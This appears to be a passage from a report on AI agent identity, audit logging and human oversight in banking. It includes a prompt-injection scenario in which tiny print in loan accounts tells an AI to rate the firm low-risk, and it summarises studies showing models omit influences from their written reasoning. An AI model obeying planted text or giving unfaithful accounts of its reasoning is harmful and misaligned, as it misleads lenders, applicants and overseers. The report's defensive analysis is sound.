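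Another limit is that these checks cover only the program and its surroundings. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as authenticating the "container" of an identity but not its content, such as the model or its instructions. If an outside supplier updates the model, the bank's program can still meet every registered condition and keep the same ID, even though the agent may now make different decisions.

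### Who answers for the agent?

The bank still has to name a person who answers for the agent. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a product for managing agents' identities, builds this into its records by requiring at least one sponsor when someone creates an agent identity. Microsoft says the product is now generally available.

A sponsor is a business representative, such as a team leader, who decides whether the agent is still needed and justifies its access. In a security incident, the sponsor may have to judge whether the agent's behaviour was expected. Sponsors can disable an agent, but they can't change its credentials or settings. According to Microsoft's documentation, that is the job of the owner, usually a developer or IT specialist. Only the sponsor is required, which seems the right priority for accountability, because a developer can explain how an agent works without knowing whether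 the lending department should be using it.

The delegating analyst is responsible for asking the agent to work on this loan, while the sponsor is responsible for the agent being available at all and for the access it has. If the agent runs on a nightly schedule, there may be no delegating employee, and the sponsor is then the obvious person to contact.

Even when an agent must have a sponsor, nobody may be paying attention to it. Microsoft accepts some groups as sponsors and gives every member a sponsor's rights. This helps when someone is on holiday, but members may each assume that another is handling the work. The person who creates an agent can also become its sponsor by default and later change jobs. A regulated organisation would do better to name one person and a deputy, and to check both names whenever staff move.

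This is a substantial job because there are so many identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 for every human identity. Most are probably not AI agents, but the ratio shows how easily organisations create accounts that nobody remembers. South recommends a formal off-boarding process like the one for employees. Cancelling a retired agent's current credential isn't enough, because someone could reactivate any registration or permissions that remain in other systems.

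### When one agent calls another

Attribution becomes harder when agents delegate to each other. Suppose the credit agent calls a valuation agent to estimate what the furniture maker's new machinery would fetch if the bank had to sell it, and the valuation agent looks up prices in a database. Using token exchange, the valuation agent can swap the token it received for a new one that keeps the analyst as the "sub", names the valuation agent as the current actor, and identifies the credit agent in an inner "act" entry. The database can then log all three identities.

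However, the standard requires the database to consider only the analyst and the current actor when it decides on access. Earlier agents are listed for information only, so the database can't refuse access because of their entries, even if the credit agent should not have started the enquiry.

The analyst's name can also disappear from the chain, most likely when the valuation agent calls the database. If a developer has given that agent its own service account, the agent may use it, and the database log will show the agent looking up prices without identifying the person it was acting for. If the authorisation server issues an impersonation token instead, the log will show the analyst's name but neither agent. When the valuation agent belongs to another company, that company may have no reason to trust the bank's token. The bank's record then stops at its request to the supplier, whose own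 record starts with a request from the bank.

Several proposals try to close these gaps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing standard doesn't define how to preserve and validate the path across successive exchanges. It proposes six sets of rules, which vary in how much of the chain later systems can see and how strongly they can verify it. One co-author works at JPMorgan Chase, which suggests that large banks regard this as a practical problem. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents across different kinds of token. Both are Internet-Drafts, working texts that lapse after about six months unless renewed, so a bank can't yet rely on suppliers to support either.

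Permissions should also shrink at each step. The credit agent may read the furniture maker's whole file, but the valuation agent needs only the list of machinery. A central server can issue a narrower token for each step, which makes cancellation easier but adds delay. Newer token formats let an agent add restrictions without contacting the server. According to South, such a token is difficult to cancel once other agents have passed it on. Otsuka and colleagues add that systems have no common vocabulary for permissions. If one company calls a permission "accounts:read" and another calls it "view-financials", software can't easily tell whether the second is narrower than the first.

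Testing each agent separately is therefore not enough for auditors. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) quotes Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, who says auditors must test the full path of actions, including unexpected ones.

### A valid identity doesn't make an instruction legitimate

Suppose the furniture maker's accounts contain an instruction in tiny print for any AI system reading them to describe the company as low-risk. The analyst doesn't notice it, but the agent reads it along with the figures and may follow it. Planting text to redirect an AI system is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives instructions and documents as one body of text and can't reliably tell which parts to obey.

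None of the identity controls would detect the problem, because the analyst did delegate the task, the agent's certificate is genuine and the token is valid. The log would correctly show that the credit agent read File 1 for the analyst. Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because an outsider who lacks authority gets the program to use its own.

Permissions still limit the damage. If the planted text contained an instruction to copy the rival joinery's accounts into the summary, the document system would refuse to open File 2. The agent could have opened it if it had been using the analyst's own login. But the agent needs File 1 for the task, so the intersection rule can't stop it from misusing that file, for example by writing a false summary.

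The way developers connect tools can make this worse. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a method of linking models to data and other software. Otsuka and colleagues warn that once an agent has logged in to an MCP server, it may gain access to every tool on it without a separate check for each. An agent that needs to read accounts might then also be able to send email, and planted text could cause it to send information out of the bank. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the agent fewer tools and requiring separate approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

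### Outside agents in customers' accounts

Banks also have to deal with agents they neither built nor chose. A customer may give an AI assistant their username and password and ask it to pay bills or move savings. To the bank, the assistant looks like the customer. This is the same arrangement as an agent using the analyst's login, except that the bank has no control over the agent.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October 2026 that major US banks had detected such agents in customer accounts. JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked outside agents, according to Daly. Most banks already allow, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets an agent see a customer's balance but not spend it. Banks have long given budgeting apps such as Quicken this kind of access.

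It is unclear how often agents misbehave in these accounts. Mills's unnamed sources said some agents seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. But they said many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, so the banks may have been guessing. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, gets a daily count of blocked agents and said there were "not many" (Dunya News, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, 2026).

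The restrictions are reasonable even if incidents are rare, because it is hard to settle who is responsible for a loss. A person in the industry told Dunya News that a transaction can't count as unauthorised if the customer shared their credentials. A customer whose assistant misunderstood a request might therefore struggle to get the money back, and the bank's log would show that the customer made the payment.

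Banks are unlikely to block agents permanently, since bankers told Mills that customers will want to use them. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards body, told Daly that limits are right until agents have verifiable credentials showing who they are and what they are authorised to do. A bank needs to know both. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would let an agent's operator sign its web requests so that a bank could recognise the operator, but it wouldn't show what the customer had asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides a signed record of the customer's instructions and, if the customer approves a particular purchase, a second signed record of that approval.

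### Are existing identity standards enough?

NIST assumes that organisations can adapt much of what they already have. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), for comment until 2 April. The paper proposes a project to show how existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, could apply to agents. The project would build examples from commercial products and produce a practical guide.

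The NIST paper consists mostly of questions. Should an agent's identity be permanent, or last only for one task? How can an organisation apply least privilege if it can't predict what an agent will need to do? If an agent combines data from several sources, how can the organisation tell how sensitive the result is and whether the user may see it? How can it link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation in a way nobody can later deny? How can it limit the harm after a prompt injection succeeds?

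The proposed scope leaves out two of the situations described above. Booth and colleagues exclude retrieval-augmented generation, so a system that only answers staff questions from the bank's documents would fall outside the project, even though it could reveal a confidential file. They also exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, the kind banks are blocking. NIST may address public-facing agents later.

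The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The demonstration project was still "planned", according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a 10 November talk by NIST's Galluzzo (2026).

Other researchers doubt that adaptation can succeed. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls for a purpose-built system with new forms of identifier and a way for agents to find each other. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe traditional identity management as structurally inadequate for agents. Otsuka and colleagues go further and argue that designers must start from first principles. They reason that people have one body and a continuous life, while anyone with the necessary files can copy an agent, and its behaviour can change between logins.

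The practical disagreement is smaller than this language suggests. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend SPIFFE and blame organisations for not applying the same discipline to machines as to people. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for use and say that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well. They also report that the payments company Block runs the two together in production, although one company's deployment shows only that the combination is feasible.

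The remaining disagreement is partly about what an identity system should do. Otsuka and colleagues want it to show that an agent is behaving as its operator declared, and current credentials fail by that standard. But the analyst's login never showed that the analyst was honest or competent either. The bank relied on other controls for that, such as approvals and reviews. Unpredictable behaviour is therefore a better argument for strengthening those controls than for replacing OAuth.

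According to South, existing standards work well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation while its user is present. They work less well when agents work alone for long periods, serve several people at once, delegate to each other or cross into another organisation. A bank can therefore give its internal credit agent its own identity now, and has little excuse for leaving it on a shared account. South's account is also consistent with the trouble with customers' agents, where the bank, the customer and the agent's operator share no system that all three trust.

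Better protocols would still leave a legal question open. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly granted the authority. If the analyst delegates a power that the bank never gave them, and a badly configured server issues the token anyway, the token will look normal. The paper proposes its own architecture, which includes a register that ties each agent to a legally responsible person. Inside a single bank, a simpler remedy is to state in the lending policy which powers an employee may delegate to an agent, and to configure the authorisation server to match.

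## What must be logged so that an AI output can be reconstructed?

An investigator usually wants to know why a particular customer got a particular outcome on a given date. Identity records show who acted and for whom. The rest of the answer depends on what else the organisation recorded at the time, because the investigator cannot question an agent instance that ended minutes after the decision.

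Suppose the owner of the furniture company applies to the same bank for a personal loan of 20,000 euros. An agent assesses the application, a credit officer confirms its recommendation, and the bank refuses the loan on 3 December 2026. In March 2028 an investigator asks why.

### The fields an investigator needs

| Question | What the log should hold |
|---|---|
| Which piece of work was this? | Case identifier, attached to every step |
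| Who acted, and for whom? | Employee, agent, agent instance, delegated authority |
| What was the agent told to do? | Input and system instructions (the standing text a developer gives the model before each task), with version |
| What software produced the output? | Model version, settings, version of the surrounding software |
| What information did it use? | Documents retrieved, with versions and passages; tool calls, with results |
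| What did it produce? | The output before anyone edited it |
| Who checked it, and what happened next? | Reviewer, material the reviewer opened, decision, final action |

Every entry also needs a time. Several of these fields are easy to record in too little detail. The name of the lending policy is little use without its version, because the bank will probably have changed the policy by 2028. The log needs the result of each tool call as well as the call itself, because the repayment database will have changed too. If the bank stores only the edited text, nobody can tell which mistakes the agent made and which the officer introduced.

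appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends technical records, including a log of each inference, a unique identifier for each dataset and a run number that lets engineers retrace how they built the model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging technical events isn't enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This is a legal argument, not a regulator's ruling, but it fits the investigator's question because even a perfect record of the agent's work wouldn't show whether the officer looked at it.

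A complete record of the refusal might look like this:

```
{
  "case_id":        "PL-2026-04817",
  "started":        "2026-12-03T09:41:07Z",
  "requested_by":   "analyst-114",
  "agent":          "credit-agent",
  "agent_instance": "7f3a",
  "authority":      "token 88213: read file of applicant 55210",
  "input":          "Assess PL-2026-04817 under current policy",
  "instructions":   "personal-loan-assessment, version 12",
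  "model":          "supplier-model-2026-10-14",
  "settings":       { "temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 2000 },
  "agent_software": "3.8.1",
  "documents": [
    { "id": "application-form", "version": "2",
      "passages": "all" },
    { "id": "personal-lending-policy", "version": "7.2",
      "passages": "4.1, 4.3" }
  ],
  "tool_calls": [
    { "time": "09:41:15Z", "tool": "repayment-history",
      "request": "applicant 55210, last 24 months",
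      "result": "2 late payments" },
    { "time": "09:41:19Z", "tool": "debt-ratio",
      "request": "income 3200, repayments 1472",
      "result": "46%" }
  ],
  "output":          "Recommend refusal. Repayments are 46% of
                      income; the limit in section 4.3 is 40%.",
  "output_time":     "2026-12-03T09:41:26Z",
  "reviewer":        "officer-027",
  "reviewer_opened": ["output", "debt-ratio result", "policy 4.3"],
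  "review_decision": "refusal confirmed, no edits",
  "review_time":     "2026-12-03T10:26:40Z",
  "final_action":    "refusal notice sent",
  "action_time":     "2026-12-03T11:05:02Z",
  "reasons_given":   "Repayments too high in relation to income"
}
```

In practice, the bank would log each step as a separate event, and an investigator could use the case identifier to gather the events into this form. The "temperature" setting controls how random the model's choice of words is, and "max_tokens" limits the length of its reply.

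With this record, the investigator can retrieve version 7.2 of the policy, confirm that the limit was 40 percent and check the arithmetic. They can also see that the officer opened the calculation before confirming it. But the record doesn't show whether the two late payments, which the agent retrieved but didn't mention, influenced the recommendation.

The software around the model should write these entries rather than the model, because a model that summarises its own actions can leave out a tool call or invent one. A gateway that passes on each request can copy it exactly.

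### What do record-keeping laws require?

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Automatically generated logs | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokerage firms | Listed business records, including communications | Mostly three or six years |
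| 21 CFR Part 11 | Drug makers and others keeping electronic records under US FDA rules | Audit trail of entries, changes and deletions | As long as the record itself |
| Regulation B | US lenders | Application, information used to assess it, notice and reasons | 25 months for consumer credit, usually 12 for business credit |

The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems and will apply to personal lending from December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation.

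The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for lenders, and a bank could probably comply with Article 12 and still be unable to explain why it refused a particular loan, because the article is mainly about monitoring the system.

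Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control, though a supplier may hold some of a deployer's logs. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law. The six-month minimum would be too short for the refused loan, because the bank could delete the record in June 2027, nine months before the investigator asked for it.

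European standards bodies are drafting technical standards that should add detail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes one on logging, transparency and human oversight, which was still a confidential working draft early in 2026, and another on logging alone. The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If that is right, a provider that doesn't know which version of the agent ran on a given day has a legal problem as well as a practical one.

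US brokerage firms already follow more detailed rules. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reproduced in the eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires them to keep some records for at least six years and many others for at least three. Those kept for three years include copies of the business communications they send and any approvals of them. The rule makes no exception for text written by software, so it appears to cover a letter that an AI agent drafts and the firm sends to a customer. It is less clear whether the rule covers prompts and discarded drafts.

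Firms that stored these records electronically once had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC has since added an alternative, with a compliance date of 3 May 2023. A firm may keep a complete, time-stamped history of changes and deletions from which it can recreate the original record. Under either option, the firm must be able to give examiners human-readable copies.

Drug makers face a similar duty under 21 CFR Part 11, the US rules on electronic records. The eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that "independently record" when operators create, modify or delete records. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. If an agent corrects a temperature reading in a batch record, for example, an inspector must still be able to see the old reading. Buta, on the blog of ISPE, a society for pharmaceutical engineers,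 complains that many teams reduce this duty to logging who changed what and when. Those details are of little use if the person who made the change can also edit the log.

### The duty to explain a refused loan

Besides keeping records, US lenders must tell applicants why they refused credit, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* contains the rule and its official commentary. The lender must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A company with revenue above $1 million gets the reasons only if it asks in writing.

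The lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored". Saying that the applicant failed the bank's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score isn't enough. If the lender uses a scoring system, it must disclose every principal factor, even one whose relevance the applicant may not see, such as the age of their car. It needn't explain how a factor counted against them. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

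According to the commentary, if an applicant passes the scoring stage but a person then refuses the loan, the reasons must relate to the factors that person reviewed. An agent that reads documents and recommends a refusal doesn't clearly belong to either stage. If the officer makes the decision, the bank needs evidence of what the officer looked at, so the sample record lists the items opened. If the officer only clicks "confirm", the bank has to find out which factors led to the agent's recommendation.

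The bureau had issued two circulars on this subject. Circular 2022-03 dealt with complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to pick a reason from a sample checklist if it wasn't the real one. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents covered by CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), in which the bureau didn't question the content of any of them.

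The commentary published by the Federal Reserve still requires lenders to give reasons that describe the factors actually considered or scored, although they no longer have an explanation of how this duty applies to algorithms. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes changes to other parts, such as the removal of liability for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group.

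CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep the application, the notice and any other recorded information they used to evaluate the applicant. A lender that decides mechanically, using only items entered into a computer, may keep just those items. An agent that also searches files and calls tools probably doesn't qualify, because it uses more than those items.

### How can a bank show that nobody changed the log?

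A bank can use a hash chain to make changes to its log detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and even a tiny change to the text gives a very different one. With a good function, nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

In a hash chain, software calculates each event's code from the event itself and the code before it:

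**h(i) = H(h(i−1), event(i))**

The chain begins with a fixed value, h(0). Here are three events from the refused loan, with invented codes much shorter than real ones:

| i | event(i) | Calculation | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads policy version 7.2 | H(h(0), event 1) | a41c |
| 2 | Agent recommends refusal | H(a41c, event 2) | 7be0 |
| 3 | Officer confirms refusal | H(7be0, event 3) | 19d5 |

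Suppose version 7.3 was already in force, and someone edits event 1 to hide the mistake. An auditor recalculates the first code and gets e830 instead of a41c. The culprit could replace a41c with e830 in the log, but the second code would then be wrong, because the software calculated it from a41c. To hide the edit, the culprit has to recalculate every later code as well.

Someone who controls the whole log can do that in a moment. The bank therefore has to keep the latest code where that person can't reach it, for instance by sending it to an outside auditor every hour. If the auditor holds 19d5 and the rewritten chain ends in a different code, the log has been altered. Checking against the auditor's copy also reveals whether the last event was deleted, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the two remaining events still form a valid chain.

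A hash chain can't detect an event that nobody recorded. All three codes would still be correct if the agent had also read the fraud team's notes through a connection that bypassed the log, or if the software had recorded the wrong policy version in the first place. To find omissions, the bank has to check the log against separate records, such as the document system's own access log or the number of model calls on the supplier's invoice.

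The chain also can't restore the original text. A brokerage firm relying on the SEC's audit-trail option would need to keep the earlier versions as well, because it must be able to recreate a record that someone has modified or deleted.

### Reconstructing a decision and re-running it

To reconstruct the refusal, the investigator uses the stored record to establish what the agent received, what it did and what the officer decided. Re-running the refusal means giving the same inputs to a working copy of the system and checking the output. A bank can reconstruct the refusal even if it is unable to re-run it.

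Random variation can make an output hard to reconstruct, because even settings meant to remove it don't always do so. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists sensitivity to small changes in wording as another weakness of language models. The bank should therefore keep the exact text of its instructions, not a description of them.

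Supplier updates are a bigger obstacle. By March 2028, the supplier may have withdrawn or refreshed the model that ran in December 2026. In Han's experiment, a refresh was enough to change an outcome. The original record could therefore be accurate even if a rerun in 2028 gave a different result. Nor would getting the same result prove that the original decision was sound.

Agents are harder to re-run because they act on live systems. If the agent calls the repayment database again, it will get the owner's history as of 2028. A proper re-run has to use the stored tool results and block any real actions, such as sending the owner a second refusal.

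Rule 17a-4 already covers a milder version of this problem. Brokerage firms must keep their reports on unusual activity in customer accounts for 18 months, or be able to produce them promptly on request. If a firm has changed its computer system and can't reproduce a report in the original format, it may use the current system but must explain each change that affected the report. If it can't reproduce the report at all, it must supply the parameters it used at the time. This seems a sensible model for AI decisions, since it lets firms change their systems but requires a record of how they were set up.

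Re-running a case can still help explain a decision if the bank does it many times. Suppose the bank runs the stored case 50 times with the late payments included and 50 times without them. If the agent recommends refusal 48 times in the first group and 12 times in the second, the late payments probably mattered, whatever reasons the agent gave. If the original model is no longer available, the results are evidence only about the model that replaced it.

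### Is a model's written reasoning an explanation?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is also an output of the model and may omit factors that affected the answer, so a log of it may not fully explain a decision.

Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that a particular answer is correct. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops Claude, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had influenced them. For some kinds of hint, the reasoning was faithful as little as 25 percent of the time.

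*Lie to Me* (2026) compared how often models mentioned the hints in their reasoning and in the answers they then gave:

| Model | Mentioned in reasoning | Mentioned in answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

A bank that stored only the answers of the first three models would therefore have lost nearly every mention of the hint, which is a good reason to keep the reasoning if the supplier makes it available. The high figures in the middle column may overstate how faithful the reasoning is, because the reasoning can mention a hint without stating that the model relied on it. Faithfulness is also hard to judge. *Lie to Me* used two automated methods, and one rated 69.7 percent of the reasoning faithful while the other rated 82.6 percent.

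Planted hints are an artificial test, and lending decisions may be different. But *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) cites other work from the same year in which models showed biases in decision tasks without mentioning them in their reasoning.

Some evidence also favours written reasoning. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) studied 11 models and found that their reasoning stays informative when they must write out intermediate steps to reach the answer. The finding assumes that models don't hide information in innocent-looking text. At the bank, this suggests that an agent's written reasoning is more trustworthy for a long calculation of the owner's debts than for an influence that needs no working, such as a foreign-sounding name, which would matter most to a discrimination investigator.

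The bank can treat the model's reasoning as a lead, but it shouldn't copy it into a refusal notice without other evidence. If the policy sets a limit of 40 percent and ordinary software applies it, the bank knows without relying on the model's explanation that a ratio of 46 percent was a reason for refusal.

### Testing the stated reasons

When a model produces a score, the bank can test its stated reasons by changing the inputs. Even then, accepted tests can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined several, including these two:

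- Sufficiency: how much does the score fall if the model sees only the stated reason? A smaller fall is better.
- Comprehensiveness: how much does the score fall if the model sees everything except the stated reason? A larger fall is better.

In an invented example, a model takes as input an applicant's late payment, high debts and new job, and outputs a refusal score of 0.90. The bank wants to know whether the late payment or the new job better explains the score.

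| Stated reason | Score with only this factor | Fall (sufficiency) | Score without this factor | Fall (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| New job | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The late payment scores higher on sufficiency because it has more effect on its own. The new job scores higher on comprehensiveness because the model gives it especially heavy weight when debts are also high. Both results are correct because the tests measure different things.

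Shanklin and colleagues argue that a lender must justify its choice of test by the purpose of the explanation. They applied this to a procedure that a US bank had proposed for selecting reasons, and found that the legal setting supported some of its choices but left others open. Regulation B accepts several methods for scoring systems, such as comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. The bank should at least log which method it used, because an examiner who uses another may get different reasons from the same model.

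Even accurate reasons may not help an applicant much. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that if a refusal has several independent grounds, fixing only the one in the notice won't change the outcome. The applicant might spend a year paying off debts, then learn that late payments alone were enough to rule out a loan. Listing all the principal reasons reduces this risk.

### Privacy, privilege and security

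A log that keeps all this can expose sensitive data. The sample record contains the owner's income, debts and late payments, and a hospital's log would contain diagnoses. Tool results may include passwords. An attacker who couldn't get into ten separate systems might find copies of their contents in the log.

For law firms, logging can also put privilege at risk, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from compulsory disclosure. If a firm copies legal advice into a log that its AI supplier's staff can read, an opponent may argue that the advice is no longer confidential. Even where privilege doesn't apply, a detailed log gives the other side in a lawsuit more to ask for.

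These are good reasons to design the log carefully, but a regulated organisation often has to keep the information somewhere. A US lender, for example, must retain the information it used to evaluate an applicant whether or not an agent was involved. It is more useful to ask how many copies the organisation needs and who can read them.

Minimisation means collecting and keeping only what the purpose requires. The sample record identifies the lending policy by name and version instead of copying its text, which works as long as the bank's archive keeps version 7.2. The software can remove passwords before it writes an entry. The bank can also set different retention periods, for example by deleting the full text of routine staff questions sooner than the record that someone asked them. The AI Act allows for this by letting data protection law override the six-month minimum. But a bank that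 removes the tool results to protect the owner's privacy may later be unable to explain the refusal to the owner.

Restricting access to logs reduces the danger without destroying evidence. The developers who maintain the agent usually need error messages and response times, not customers' incomes. A bank can encrypt the content, give the key only to a few investigators and log every time they use it. A law firm can store the content separately for each client, so that a lawyer barred from a case can't read about it in the log. Part 11 also limits access to authorised people and calls for confidentiality where appropriate.

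An organisation can also store a hash instead of the content. If the owner later produces a bank statement, the bank can hash it and check whether the agent saw exactly the same file. But a hash can't recreate a lost document, so hashes alone aren't enough where Rule 17a-4 requires a brokerage firm to keep readable copies.

Simple hashes also protect short facts poorly. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so a computer can hash them all almost instantly and see which one matches. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to each fact before hashing it and store the number separately.

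The same technique lets the bank delete data without breaking the hash chain. If an event contains the owner's income and the bank later erases it, nobody can recalculate that event's hash. The bank can instead keep the income in a separate encrypted store and put only its randomised hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the income and the random number. The chain can still be verified, and the remaining hash is practically useless for guessing the income.

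## When does human review count as oversight?

The log of the refused personal loan shows that a credit officer opened the agent's calculation and the relevant section of the policy before confirming the refusal, but it can't show whether the officer would have noticed a wrong income figure. Whether an officer notices depends on how the bank organises the review and how good people are at spotting an AI system's mistakes.

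### Forms of review

A bank can review an AI system's work in the ways it already reviews human work. A credit officer approves a proposal before it takes effect, sometimes with a second person's approval, and a review team checks a sample of loans afterwards. In live monitoring, an employee watches a system, such as the one that sends payments, and can stop it. Under escalation, junior staff settle ordinary cases and pass unusual ones to someone senior.

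The OCC's framework for examiners uses two terms for human involvement. According to Morrison Foerster, human-in-the-loop generally means a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

Both kinds of approval put a person in the loop, and live monitoring puts one on the loop. Sampling does neither, because the reviewer reads the file after the customer has received the money or the refusal letter, but it may still reveal that the agent needs fixing. Escalation puts a person in the loop for exceptions and leaves all other cases to the agent.

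As with other controls, the OCC suggests more direct human oversight where a mistake would have worse consequences. A high volume of cases can make this impractical. An agent that releases thousands of payments an hour can do great harm, which is a reason to have a person approve each payment, but no department could review them all.

Live monitoring would avoid that bottleneck, but it is hard to give supervisors the "practical ability" to intervene. The Parliament Magazine describes the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom a self-driving test car hit in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator had full authority to brake but no time to do so. Similarly, if an agent releases ten payments a minute and a supervisor needs five minutes to understand an alert, 50 more payments go out before the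 supervisor can stop it. Holding every payment for ten minutes would give the supervisor time to cancel them.

Escalation works only if exceptions are recognised. As the trade with a negative price showed, an agent may escalate a problem in one run but not in the next, so a bank shouldn't rely on the model alone to recognise them. Ordinary software can send a case to a person when the amount exceeds a limit, a document is missing, or the agent's result differs from that of the bank's conventional scoring model.

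### What European law requires of a reviewer

In the EU, the quality of a human review can determine which legal rules apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a personal loan is a standard example. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions based on the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

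In their guidelines, European data protection authorities call for meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "confirm".

The Court of Justice of the EU extended the article's reach in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to meet their payments, and a lender refused credit to an applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. On SCHUFA's reading, applicants would have struggled to get an explanation from anyone,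 because the lender usually didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it is less certain that it applies to an agent and an officer inside one bank. The practical question is still whether the officer makes the decisions. If the officer confirms 995 of every 1,000 refusals, the agent may be right that often, but if the officer also spends under a minute on each, the bank will find it hard to argue that a person made the decisions.

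Article 14 of the AI Act requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An officer who needs a manager's permission to overrule the agent arguably lacks that authority. These duties, like the Act's other high-risk duties, do not apply yet.

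Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. This matters because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how many cases an officer has to finish in a morning.

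### Do reviewers notice wrong advice?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent. The wrong suggestions were deliberate and far more common than a hospital would tolerate, so the drop may not be the same size in practice.

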